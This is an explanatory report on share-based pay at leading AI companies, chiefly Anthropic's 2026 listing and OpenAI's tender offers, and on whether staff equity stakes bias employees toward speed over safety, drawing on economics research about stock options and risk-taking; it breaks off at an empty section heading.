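# Share-based pay at AI companies and whether it biases staff toward racing ahead

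## How AI company staff are paid in shares, and how much they hold

Share-based pay consists of an employer's own shares, or rights to them, given on top of a cash salary. Technology companies have used it for decades. A young company has little cash but hopes to grow, so it offers new staff shares that can end up worth far more than their salaries if it does. Share-based pay also gives staff a reason to stay, because they receive most of the shares only if they do.

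Paying staff in shares is common, but it has become contentious at the companies building the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say their purpose is to make advanced AI turn out well for humanity, and leaders of both have warned that it could turn out very badly. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned buyers about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Staff who might one day have to argue for delaying a product, or resign over it, own shares whose price depends partly on that product. Critics think this pushes staff toward speed and keeps them quiet. Others reply that many staff came for the mission and resist the pressure, or that owners have strong reasons to avoid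 a disaster. Each of these views depends on what staff own, when it becomes theirs and when they can sell it.

A person's stake is everything they gain or lose when the company's share price moves, including shares that they have not yet earned.

### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which the company normally sets at about the share's value on the day of the grant. If the share price later rises, the employee can buy at the old price and keep the difference. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so someone with 10,000 options at that average exercise price could pay $29,100 for stock worth $830,000. An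 option becomes worthless if the share price falls below the exercise price, but these options behave almost exactly like shares because the price would have to fall by more than 96 per cent for that to happen.

A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give an employee a share at a later date if certain conditions are met. The employee pays no exercise price, so the RSU keeps some value as long as the share does. Private companies often require both that the employee stay for a set time and that the company list on a stock exchange or be sold. Tax is due when the employee receives the share, so the second condition helps protect employees from owing a large tax bill on shares they can't sell.

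OpenAI for years used a stranger instrument. It began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 it capped what investors could earn and gave staff profit participation units, which were claims on a part of the subsidiary's future profits. There were no such profits to distribute. In practice a unit was worth whatever outside investors would pay for it when the company let staff sell, so a holder's wealth rose and fell with OpenAI's valuation much as a shareholder's would. OpenAI reorganised the subsidiary as a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock in October 2025. (A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns; Anthropic is one too.)

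### One grant, from offer letter to cash

Suppose an engineer joins a private AI company whose shares are worth $20 each. Her offer includes a salary and 80,000 restricted stock units (RSUs), worth $1.6 million that day.

She does not own any of these units yet. Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own granted shares, and at American technology companies it usually runs for four years. It traditionally starts with a cliff, an initial period of service before any shares vest, most often a year (OpenAI has since dropped its own). With a one-year cliff, she gets nothing if she leaves in month eleven. At month twelve, 20,000 units vest, and another 5,000 vest each quarter after that. After two years, she has 40,000 vested units and 40,000 unvested ones, which she would lose if she left then.

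She still has no cash, because a private company's shares have no open market. Her one realistic chance to sell is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell vested shares at a set price to investors or back to the company. The company picks the date and price, and usually caps how much each person can sell. Suppose she decides not to sell.

Then the company lists at $83 a share. Her vested shares are now worth $3.32 million before tax, and so are her unvested ones. She cannot sell all her vested shares immediately, because a listing normally comes with a lock-up, a period when insiders may not sell, to keep them from flooding the market in the first week. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, Anthropic's lock-up let non-founder staff sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first trading day and makes another 35 per cent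 eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings. If those percentages apply to her vested shares, she can sell 4,000 at once and 14,000 some months later, and must wait longer for the remaining 22,000. While she holds all 80,000 vested and unvested shares, each $1 change in the share price changes her wealth by $80,000, and for a while she can do very little to reduce that exposure.

### The record of tender offers

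By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight tender offers in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion, according to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, which cites the technology news site The Information. In the largest of these, in October 2025, staff sold $6.6 billion of equity at a valuation of $500 billion. 李's *IPO前再套现*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that current and former staff sold about $7 billion more in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. The article misdates the $6.6 billion sale to 2024. Together, these sales have paid OpenAI's staff more than $16 billion in cash before any listing.

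The company lets staff sell shares in a tender offer because people who have been fully vested for years, and who may owe tax on shares they cannot sell, grow restless. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-markets data firm Caplight, told The Information that at that point "you start to feel a lot of pressure" to let staff sell, as HR Reporter quotes him. A tender offer should reduce any bias, since a researcher who has sold half her shares stands to gain or lose half as much from the next product launch. New grants then increase her stake again.

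Anthropic has held fewer employee share sales. Its first was a buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued the company at $58 billion, and another sale followed in early 2026 at a $350 billion valuation. In the 2026 sale, staff kept a substantial part of their equity and investors could not buy as much as they wanted, according to *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO*, from the investment news site Whalesbook. Press accounts sometimes call the sale undersubscribed, which is misleading because the shortage was of sellers. Whalesbook takes the decision to keep shares as confidence in the company's future, but employees may also have been waiting for a listing, possibly months away, or planning around taxes. Whatever their motive, they had passed up a chance to sell a good part of the equity they held going into the listing.

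### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced at the close of the offering that it and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The existing holders sold only 23.6 million of those shares, for just under $2 billion. *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders realised the same sum, so these sellers were probably all, or nearly all, founders.

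In August, Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The final terms release shares in stages. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Michael Kramer calculated from the prospectus that up to 315 million shares belonging to non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could be sold on the first day. Further batches of 303 million to 353 million shares, including stock held by outside investors, can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more follow on the second full trading day after the annual results, and the rest over the following year, mostly in the weeks after each earnings report.

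Staff can therefore sell only in the weeks the earnings calendar allows, and what they get depends on the share price in those weeks. Anthropic also issues its non-founder employees a special class of share that lets them vote on a few matters but carries no economic rights.

### What the $232 billion counts

On the day of the listing, several outlets reported that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a total of $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The figure is real, but it measures something unusual.

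EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) bases its total on 2.8 billion shares at $83 each. According to Anthropic's final prospectus, option holders could buy about 1.774 billion of these shares, and the company had promised the other 1.027 billion or so as restricted stock units (RSUs). Divided among 5,300 people, the $232.5 billion averages $43.9 million each.

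The $232 billion leaves out almost all of the co-founders' wealth, because nearly all of their shares are ordinary stock that they own outright, which it does not count. In *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, Gerut (2026) found from the first version of the filing that each co-founder holds between 231 million and 244 million shares. Of these, only 2,185,400 are options that each founder could already exercise, and 639,500 are RSUs due to vest soon after the listing. The $232 billion probably does include the founders' options and RSUs. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the two founders whose pay Anthropic discloses, each received about 1.4 million more options and 2.9 million more RSUs during 2026, and Gerut infers that the other five got the same. Even if none of these grants overlap, the seven founders' awards come to a little over $4 billion, less than 2 per cent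 of the pool.

The answer matters a good deal for the average, as a little arithmetic at the $83 price shows.

| What goes into the sum | Total | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options and unvested RSUs, as reported | $232.5 billion | 5,300 | $43.9 million |
| The same, without the founders and their awards | about $228 billion | 5,293 | about $43 million |
| The same as reported, plus the founders' ordinary shares | about $370 billion | 5,300 | about $70 million |
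| What would be left for other staff if the $232.5 billion had already contained the founders' shares | about $93 billion | 5,293 | about $18 million |

The second row gives the fair figure for ordinary staff. Assuming that seven billionaires were inflating the headline number would lead to something like the figure in the last row, which would be wrong by more than half.

The figure also ignores tax and the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. It may include options held by people who have left, while dividing only by current staff. None of the RSUs in it had met their service condition by the day of the listing. At $83 each, they are worth about $85 billion, or about $16 million per person, and their holders forfeit them if they leave. Some of the options are presumably unvested too, but the published totals do not separate them.

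However, the sum omits shares that staff already own outright, such as the 40,000 vested shares of the engineer above. The lock-up terms give some idea of how large that omission is. If the 315 million shares released on the first day were a tenth of what the eligible people held, those people held about 3.15 billion shares, more than the entire pool of options and RSUs. That number includes former staff, directors and consultants, so it is a rough check at best. Still, the combined stake of Anthropic's staff is unlikely to be much below $232 billion before tax and may well be above it.

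### Why the average misleads

Prospectuses give total holdings but not how they are divided among staff, so figures for the distribution come from outside estimates. According to modelling by Hill.com that Cameron cites, up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million after the listing, and 600 early employees had more than $100 million. Fore, drawing on the broadcaster CNBC, puts the $100 million group at 400 or more. If the 2,800 figure is right, the median of the 5,300 employees had something near $10 million, which is less than a quarter of the mean.

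Most of the gap comes from when people joined. Companies tend to set a grant in dollars and convert it to shares at the current price, so its later value depends on how much the share price rises afterwards. Anthropic's value rose about 26-fold between its $58 billion valuation in 2025 and its $1.5 trillion listing, though its share price rose by less because the company kept issuing new shares. A $1 million grant made at the $58 billion valuation could have grown to $20 million or more. The same grant made at the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 would have reached about $1.5 million by November, with little or none of it vested. Both hires may be involved in discussing whether to delay a model. The early hire has far more money at risk, while nearly all of the recent hire's depends on staying employed.

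OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The total was about 46 per cent of the company's revenue, and the average was roughly six times Google's before it went public, after adjusting for inflation. OpenAI's figure covers one year's pay, whereas Anthropic's $44 million average is the value, at the latest share price, of holdings built up over several years, so the common comparison between them doesn't show which company's staff have more at stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held no equity in the company when Fore wrote in February 2026.

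### Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta

Two other leading AI developers are part of much larger companies. Researchers at Google DeepMind receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta's AI staff receive stock in Meta. Both companies have been publicly traded for years, so employees can generally sell shares soon after they vest, except during blackout periods around earnings, and don't need a tender offer to do so.

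The link between work and wealth is also looser for AI staff at Alphabet and Meta than at Anthropic. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and cloud computing and Meta from advertising, whereas Anthropic's business is its models. If DeepMind held back a model for three months, the effect on Alphabet's share price would be hard to separate from everything else that moves it. But investors now value Alphabet and Meta partly on their prospects in AI, and a pay package worth tens of millions is a large stake at any company. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, which gives DeepMind's researchers a small indirect interest in a rival's success. Anthropic disclosed that Google was among the companies that bought non-voting shares alongside the public offering.

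### Falling prices and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic went public after AI shares had fallen during the autumn. Analysts at Yorkville Ives, quoted by Cameron, described investors as "very nervous on the overall tech trade". Media reports before the offering had suggested a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and the actual valuation was at the bottom of that range. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and ended the second at $88.30.

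The pool of staff options and RSUs fell from about $312 billion at the opening price to about $247 billion by the second evening, a drop of some $12 million per employee. The engineer with 80,000 shares would have lost more than $1.8 million on paper. It is unclear how much of this drop was due to the wider fall. Kramer, in MarketWatch, attributes it to supply instead, since billions of locked-up shares are due to reach the market over the following year. At $88.30 the shares were still above the offer price, and staff with options at $2.91 had kept nearly all of their gain.

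OpenAI is private, so its share price doesn't move daily and changes only when someone does a deal. The August 2026 tender offer used the valuation from the March funding round. A fall in listed AI shares would affect staff holdings later, through a lower price in the next deal or a longer wait for a listing. OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 without announcing a date, and by August the listing looked like it might slip to 2027, according to Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*. Until the listing, employees can turn shares into cash mainly when the company chooses to arrange a sale.

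## The argument that a stake favours speed, premise by premise

Critics of share-based pay at AI companies usually make their case in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Staff at the leading AI companies hold large stakes.
2. Slowing down lowers the value of those stakes.
3. Staff can affect how fast their company goes.
4. People respond to the prospect of losing that much money.
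5. So staff lean toward speed.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It requires only that close decisions favour speed more often than they would if the same people were paid only salaries. That can happen without anyone knowingly choosing money over safety.

The holdings at Anthropic and OpenAI bear out the claim that stakes are large. The other premises are shakier.

### Whether slowing down costs a company value

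As a rough calculation, suppose a short delay makes all of a company's future profits arrive six weeks late and changes nothing else. An investor who discounts future money at 10 per cent a year would then value the company about 1.1 per cent lower. For Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, that is about $16 billion, a much smaller drop than the 9 per cent the shares fell on their second day of trading, without any delay.

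The larger danger is that rivals use the six weeks to take customers. Anthropic faced a mild version of this in the third quarter of 2026, when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Its revenue still grew 45 per cent in three months, to $16.8 billion, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered that disappointing and put the drop in the company's value on prediction markets at about 4 per cent. He thought the drop was that small only because traders already knew about the company's difficulties. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research needed to build better AI. He puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can hardly meet without fast growth.

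Anthropic has told investors that it may not put their returns first. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stress that it is a public benefit corporation, so anyone buying the shares, or accepting them as pay, has notice that a decision could go against the share price. But the company also warned of losses from going too fast. As Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, it told investors that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, leading to accidents, regulation or damage to its reputation that would hurt the business. (Whether owners also have a reason to fear an outright catastrophe is a separate argument, taken up later.)

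Anthropic has twice turned down business on principle or for safety reasons, and the financial cost is unclear in both cases. In early 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, a phrase that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the time of the prospectus, a district court had largely sided with Anthropic and an appeals panel had upheld the label. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could put customers off.

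The company lost government contracts, but its Claude app went to the top of the US app store charts after the row, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, found it unclear whether the refusal had reduced revenue overall. She says the same of Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion early in the year to $965 billion in May, so a much larger gain masked any loss from the refusal. Both decisions also concerned who may use a model, so they are weak evidence of how much money a company would lose by building its next model later.

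A closer case came on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

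The movement in Anthropic's share price after its six-week delay is the best single piece of evidence against the premise that slowing down lowers the value of a stake, but it is weak evidence, because nobody knows what the shares would have done otherwise. Investors may have liked the caution, or thought six weeks too short to matter. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also notes that the delay left current products on sale. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would affect revenue sooner. Still, Anthropic did slow down slightly, a month after Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that it would not do so on its own, and its share price did not visibly suffer.

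If a company stopped building more capable models for good, or for years while its rivals carried on, it would lose most of the growth that investors have paid for. So the premise is doubtful for a delay of weeks but very likely true for dropping out of the race. A company might need to drop out in response to a serious safety warning.

Staff may also misjudge how much money a delay would cost them. AI Impacts, a research group, points out on its blog that many people hurrying to build AI does not show that hurrying best serves their own interests, since they may be mistaken about their incentives. The same could be true of an engineer who assumes that every postponed launch makes her poorer, but that belief would bias her even if it were false.

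### What one employee can change

The most obvious weakness of the argument is that one employee's objection rarely causes a delay. Someone who holds 0.001 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion has a stake of $10 million, and would lose $100,000 if a delay cut the valuation by 1 per cent. But if speaking up has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing the delay, the expected loss through the share price is $1,000.

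Economists call this a free-rider problem. Each shareholder gains from whatever everyone else does to raise the price, so has little reason to do much themselves. But an employee who is dismissed bears the whole loss alone. If our employee has $4 million in unvested shares and a one-in-a-hundred chance of being fired for objecting, the expected loss is $40,000, forty times the loss through the share price. The probabilities are invented, but the gap would remain with quite different ones.

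Suppose an employee's stake is worth *S*, a delay would lower the share price by a fraction *d*, and the chance that the employee's act causes the delay is *p*. The employee's expected loss through the share price is then *p* × *d* × *S*. If their unvested shares are worth *U* and the chance that speaking up gets them dismissed is *q*, their expected loss through dismissal is *q* × *U*. For a junior researcher, *p* is tiny, but *q* may not be.

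The sums grow quickly toward the top of the company. These are the losses from a 1 per cent fall, using Anthropic's offer price of $83 for every row but the first:

| Holder | Stake | Loss if the shares fall 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 0.001 per cent of a $1 trillion company | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee (options and unvested RSUs) | $43.9 million | $439,000 |
| One Anthropic co-founder | about $20 billion | about $200 million |
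| All Anthropic staff options and unvested RSUs | $232.5 billion | $2.3 billion |

A co-founder has more influence than the engineer as well as more wealth, since a chief executive who decides on a delay has a *p* close to one. An extra $200 million may not matter much to someone with $20 billion, and *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to giving away 80 per cent of their wealth. But if the share price directly affects anyone's decisions, it probably affects those of the people at the top.

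I don't think the free-rider objection settles the matter, because it assumes that the employee is asking how to get richer. But she might instead be writing a risk assessment and sincerely asking whether the company should delay. Her small influence reduces the personal cost of a delay and her contribution to the public benefit by the same factor, so *p* drops out of the comparison. She is still weighing a safer world against losing $100,000, and the money can bias her answer even if her answer has little effect on the company's decision.

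Staff acting together are also much harder to ignore than one employee. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that the prospect of staff resistance could give leaders a strong reason never to pause. For example, a pause would leave many of the researchers who build the most capable models without their usual work. These researchers tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they could rally colleagues against the decision or leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them. The author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the companies govern themselves, but OpenAI's staff showed some of this power when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

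Much of that mechanism would work without shares, because people dislike losing their projects. Shares add an interest that all holders have in common, including those whose projects are safe. Acting together makes it more likely that staff decide whether a delay happens, and so whether each of them loses the $100,000, though it does not increase the loss itself. One reply to the post recommends paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the company stopped work on capabilities.

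This has some practical importance at Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees, who hold shares, can together overrule the trust that generally elects most of the board. The trust's members have no financial interest in the company, which should otherwise keep the final say independent of anyone's stake. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. November's delay did not test that. Rojas reported that the delay moved more than 100 technical staff from building frontier models to safety work, and it is too early to know how many of them will mind the change.

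### Four routes from a stake to conduct

People clearly respond to money, but "respond" can mean at least four different things here, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The marginal incentive is the change in a person's own wealth that results from their own act's effect on the share price. If this incentive affects behaviour, the effect should grow with both a person's stake and their influence. Executives with large holdings should resist delays more than executives of equal rank with small ones, and an executive should resist less after selling most of her shares. Among junior staff, the size of a holding should make almost no difference. Voluntary sales are a poor test, however, because people may sell after losing faith in the company.

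Forfeiture cost is the value a person gives up by leaving or being dismissed now. It explains silence better than enthusiasm for speed, because someone who thinks a launch is reckless can say nothing and wait for the next batch of shares to vest. If forfeiture keeps staff quiet, objections and protest resignations should bunch just after large vesting dates. They should bunch more than ordinary departures do, since people in any technology job tend to wait for their shares before moving on. Many former employees still own vested shares, so they lose if the price falls, but they have no unvested shares to protect. If they speak much more freely than current staff with similar holdings, forfeiture is a likelier cause of the silence than the share price. However, former employees also no longer answer to their managers, which could explain some of the difference.

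The cost at Anthropic is high, with unvested RSUs averaging about $16 million per employee at the offer price. It did not stop Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before his equity would have vested. We cannot tell from one resignation how many others stayed quiet.

Very high pay may attract people who care more about money, and the most worried employees may leave, so a company could come to favour speed even if no individual changes their mind. With this selection effect, newer hires would differ from earlier ones on their first day, before their shares could influence them, and would not change their minds after selling. Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant told Mills that Anthropic's interviewer had asked how they would feel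 if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety and the stock went to zero. The question is sensible, but answers to a well-known question mostly reflect preparation, and Mills also reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

A self-serving belief is a sincere belief shaped by the believer's interests. An engineer with $40 million in shares may come to find the arguments for danger a little less convincing, without ever thinking about her shares. Asking her whether the money affects her judgement won't help much, because she can't report an influence she hasn't noticed. The free-rider objection doesn't apply to this kind of influence, since owning shares can change what she believes even if she has no power over their price.

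To detect whether a stake makes staff underestimate danger, a researcher would need people who see the same evidence but hold different stakes for reasons unrelated to their views. AI companies have created such differences by accident, because two engineers who accepted the same dollar grant a few weeks apart, one just before a funding round and one just after, could end up with shares worth very different amounts. If the richer engineer in each pair gave lower estimates of danger in an anonymous survey, self-serving belief would be the natural explanation. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

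### Loyalty, ambition and fear of a rival

People also hurry and keep quiet for reasons that would remain if every AI company paid in cash. Loyalty to colleagues makes dissent unpleasant. Its effect should continue after people sell their shares and be strongest in close teams, whatever their members own. Ambition makes people want to build the best model first and have their names on it. It should also affect academic researchers and leaders without equity. OpenAI raced under Sam Altman, a chief executive who owned no equity in it, which is harder to explain if shares are the main cause.

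Fear that a rival will win is the most serious alternative to shares as an explanation for why AI companies favour speed. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which companies cut corners on safety because the rewards for being first are huge. Each company might prefer a slower race but finds it difficult to slow down alone. This explanation doesn't involve staff shares. The researchers also found that a company that convincingly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too.

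Staff who hurry only for fear that a rival might get there first should welcome a slowdown that binds every company. Staff protecting their shares have less reason to welcome it, because a slower industry may earn less, although a shared slowdown at least wouldn't send customers to a competitor. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could throttle AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

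That fits fear of a rival better than greed. But Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so most staff at these companies did not sign, and signing has few consequences while no such framework exists. Stronger evidence would be how many signatories would support a long delay at their own company if its competitors refused to follow.

Competition and share ownership can also reinforce each other. The argument "If we stop, someone worse will win" may be true, but it is also convenient for a shareholder to believe. Colleagues at one company face the same rivals, so if those with more shares find the argument more persuasive than those with fewer, competition can't be the only reason they believe it.

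## What share-based pay does to risk-taking and reporting in other industries

No AI company has published data that would separate the effect of a financial stake on staff from that of loyalty, ambition or fear of a rival. Researchers know more about other industries, where listed companies have disclosed their executives' pay for decades and lawsuits have exposed many of the companies' failures. Most of the studies concern stock options, though, which don't reward risk to the same degree as shares.

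### Why an option rewards risk more than a share

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and its chief executive can approve a gamble with an even chance of taking the price to $140 or $40. The average result is $90, so shareholders would want her to turn it down. But suppose she holds options to buy shares at $100, which expire soon. She makes $40 on each option if the gamble succeeds, and if it fails she lets them expire and loses nothing. Her average gain is $20 an option, whereas refusing the gamble would earn her nothing.

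Economists call this the convexity effect, because a graph of the option's payoff is flat below the exercise price and rises above it. But options also rise and fall by larger percentages than the shares, so an executive with most of her wealth in options may become more cautious if she dislikes risk. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, call this the magnification effect, following the economist Stephen Ross. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

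The convexity effect nearly vanishes when the share price is far above the exercise price. For example, an Anthropic employee might hold an option with an exercise price of $2.91 when the share price is $83. The same gamble, in percentage terms, would take the share price to $116.20 or $33.20, and she would lose $8.30 on average, as would someone holding a share. RSUs also behave like shares. Findings about options therefore apply best to AI staff whose options have an exercise price near today's share price.

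Shareholders, too, can lose no more than their whole holding, however much harm the company does to other people. In a disaster that cost far more than the company is worth, other people would bear most of the loss, even if staff held plain shares.

### Options, volatility and product recalls

The effect of options on executives is hard to measure because boards choose who gets them. A board that wants bold expansion may grant more options and also approve riskier projects, so options and risk would rise together even if the options had no effect. Shue and Townsend addressed this problem by using the timing of grants. Their data covered chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, from 1992 to 2010.

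Some boards fix the dollar value of a chief executive's yearly option grant for a cycle, usually two years, and then raise it. Because the raise is scheduled, it shouldn't coincide with a sudden appetite for risk. Executives might renegotiate early, so Shue and Townsend used start dates predicted from the length of the previous cycle rather than the actual ones. In the predicted years, the value of new options grew by about 15 per cent more than in other years, and the company's share price became more volatile.

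Their second method compared executives who receive a fixed dollar value of options with those who receive a fixed number. When share prices rise across an industry, the fixed number becomes worth more, for reasons that no single executive controls. Across the two methods, a 10 per cent increase in new options raised volatility by 2.8 to 4.2 per cent. In years when the grant was predicted to grow but didn't, volatility didn't rise significantly.

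This is strong evidence that pay changes what executives do, but volatility measures risk to shareholders, which is quite different from risk to the public. Nearly half of the increase in volatility came from extra borrowing, which makes a company's shares swing more even if its business stays the same. Shue and Townsend found no clear effect on investment. The effect on volatility looked about twice as large in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to take risks, but that difference could easily be chance. Shue and Townsend also warn that very large grants might make an executive more cautious if most of her wealth is in one company. The same reasoning could apply to an AI founder with $20 billion in one company's shares.

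*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) links stock options to product recalls, which bear more directly on public safety. The study covered a large sample of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. It measured the share of chief executives' pay that came as options over two years, then looked for recalls in the following year, as Adam Wowak explains in a passage reproduced in *Consumer Safety* (Romanek, 2015). Companies that relied more on options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them.

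This result concerns a relevant kind of harm, but unlike Shue and Townsend's, it could easily reflect some other cause. For example, a board in a hurry might both choose option-heavy pay and push products out early. The number of recalls also depends on how readily a company admits a fault. According to a University of South Carolina summary (2015), the link was weaker under founders and long-serving chief executives, and founders still run both Anthropic and OpenAI. The study did not cover restricted stock, which makes up a large part of what AI staff hold. It supports a general worry about executives whose pay rewards success more than it punishes failure, but it does not estimate the effect at an AI company.

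### Why companies pay ordinary staff in shares

Most employees can't borrow money for the company or approve a launch. Chang (2001), explaining the work of the Stanford economist Paul Oyer, gives the example of a new manager at a multibillion-dollar company who creates $1 million of value for shareholders but might receive less than a dollar through his options.

Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested whether companies could justify broad option grants as a way to motivate staff. Using a survey of option plans from the National Center for Employee Ownership, an American nonprofit, they asked what would have to be true for grants to middle managers at 216 companies to be worth their cost. At one company with more than 10,000 employees, a middle manager's grant was worth $272,000 but covered only about 0.0001 per cent of the company. To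 justify the grant, the options would have to make her produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost her the equivalent of about two cents, while the risk in the options would cost her the equivalent of $22,600 a year. Oyer and Schaefer thought it implausible that an employer would have no cheaper way to get such easy work done.

They concluded that companies give ordinary staff options to attract and keep them. At 205 of the 216 companies, an employee who is fairly tolerant of risk and expects the share price to rise by 25 per cent a year would prefer the actual package to a cash salary that is equally expensive for the company. Options therefore select for employees who are optimistic about the share price. At an AI company, though, these optimists may also be frightened of the technology, since someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may well expect both large profits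 and large dangers.

Options also help a company keep staff because their value tends to rise when rivals are bidding for the same people. Court rulings on the inevitable disclosure doctrine provided a natural experiment that supports this. Where American courts accepted the doctrine, an employer could stop a departing worker from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably expose trade secrets. When courts rejected it, affected companies gave more options to both executives and ordinary staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020). The response was stronger at companies with rivals nearby. AI companies compete for a small group of researchers, many of them in San Francisco, so retention is an obvious reason for their large grants. But grants that make it expensive to join a rival have the same effect on staff who want to leave in protest,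 whether or not the company intended it.

The incentive per dollar of value created is small even at Anthropic. An average employee with $43.9 million in a $1.5 trillion company would gain about $29 from each $1 million she added to its value. Oyer and Schaefer allow an exception for actions that matter enormously to the company's value, take the employee almost no effort and are very hard for the employer to observe. Keeping quiet about a worrying test result could fit, because it takes no effort, managers may never learn of it, and in rare cases it could decide whether a major launch goes ahead. Oyer also told Chang that his argument had "nothing to say about startups", where he considered options very strong incentives. Anthropic is hard to classify because it has a startup's headcount and a giant company's valuation.

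Other researchers think that broad option plans do change how ordinary staff work. *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance* (Hochberg and Lindsey, 2010) found that companies whose staff had stronger option incentives later performed better. It used an instrumental variables approach, which tries to isolate differences in pay unrelated to a company's prospects. According to NCEO's *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*, the data covered S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2004. Moving from the bottom quarter of companies to the top quarter, ranked by incentive per employee, raised the yearly return on assets by about 0.17 percentage points. The gain appeared only in the half of companies with fewer employees. Hochberg and Lindsey had to infer which companies had broad plans from the grants to their top executives, so they will have misclassified some.

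By contrast, a study by Nicole Bastian Johnson of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues found that options improved performance when executives held them, but found no evidence of a similar effect among other staff (Innovations Report, *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers*).

We can learn little from either result about stakes as large as those at AI companies. Hochberg and Lindsey measured incentives by delta, which in this field usually means the change in a holding's value when the share price moves by 1 per cent. Their average was about $760 per employee. On that definition, the figure at Anthropic is about $439,000, more than 500 times as much. An effect too small to detect at $760 could be important at $439,000, but nobody has data on how the effect grows with delta.

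### Options and silence during misreporting

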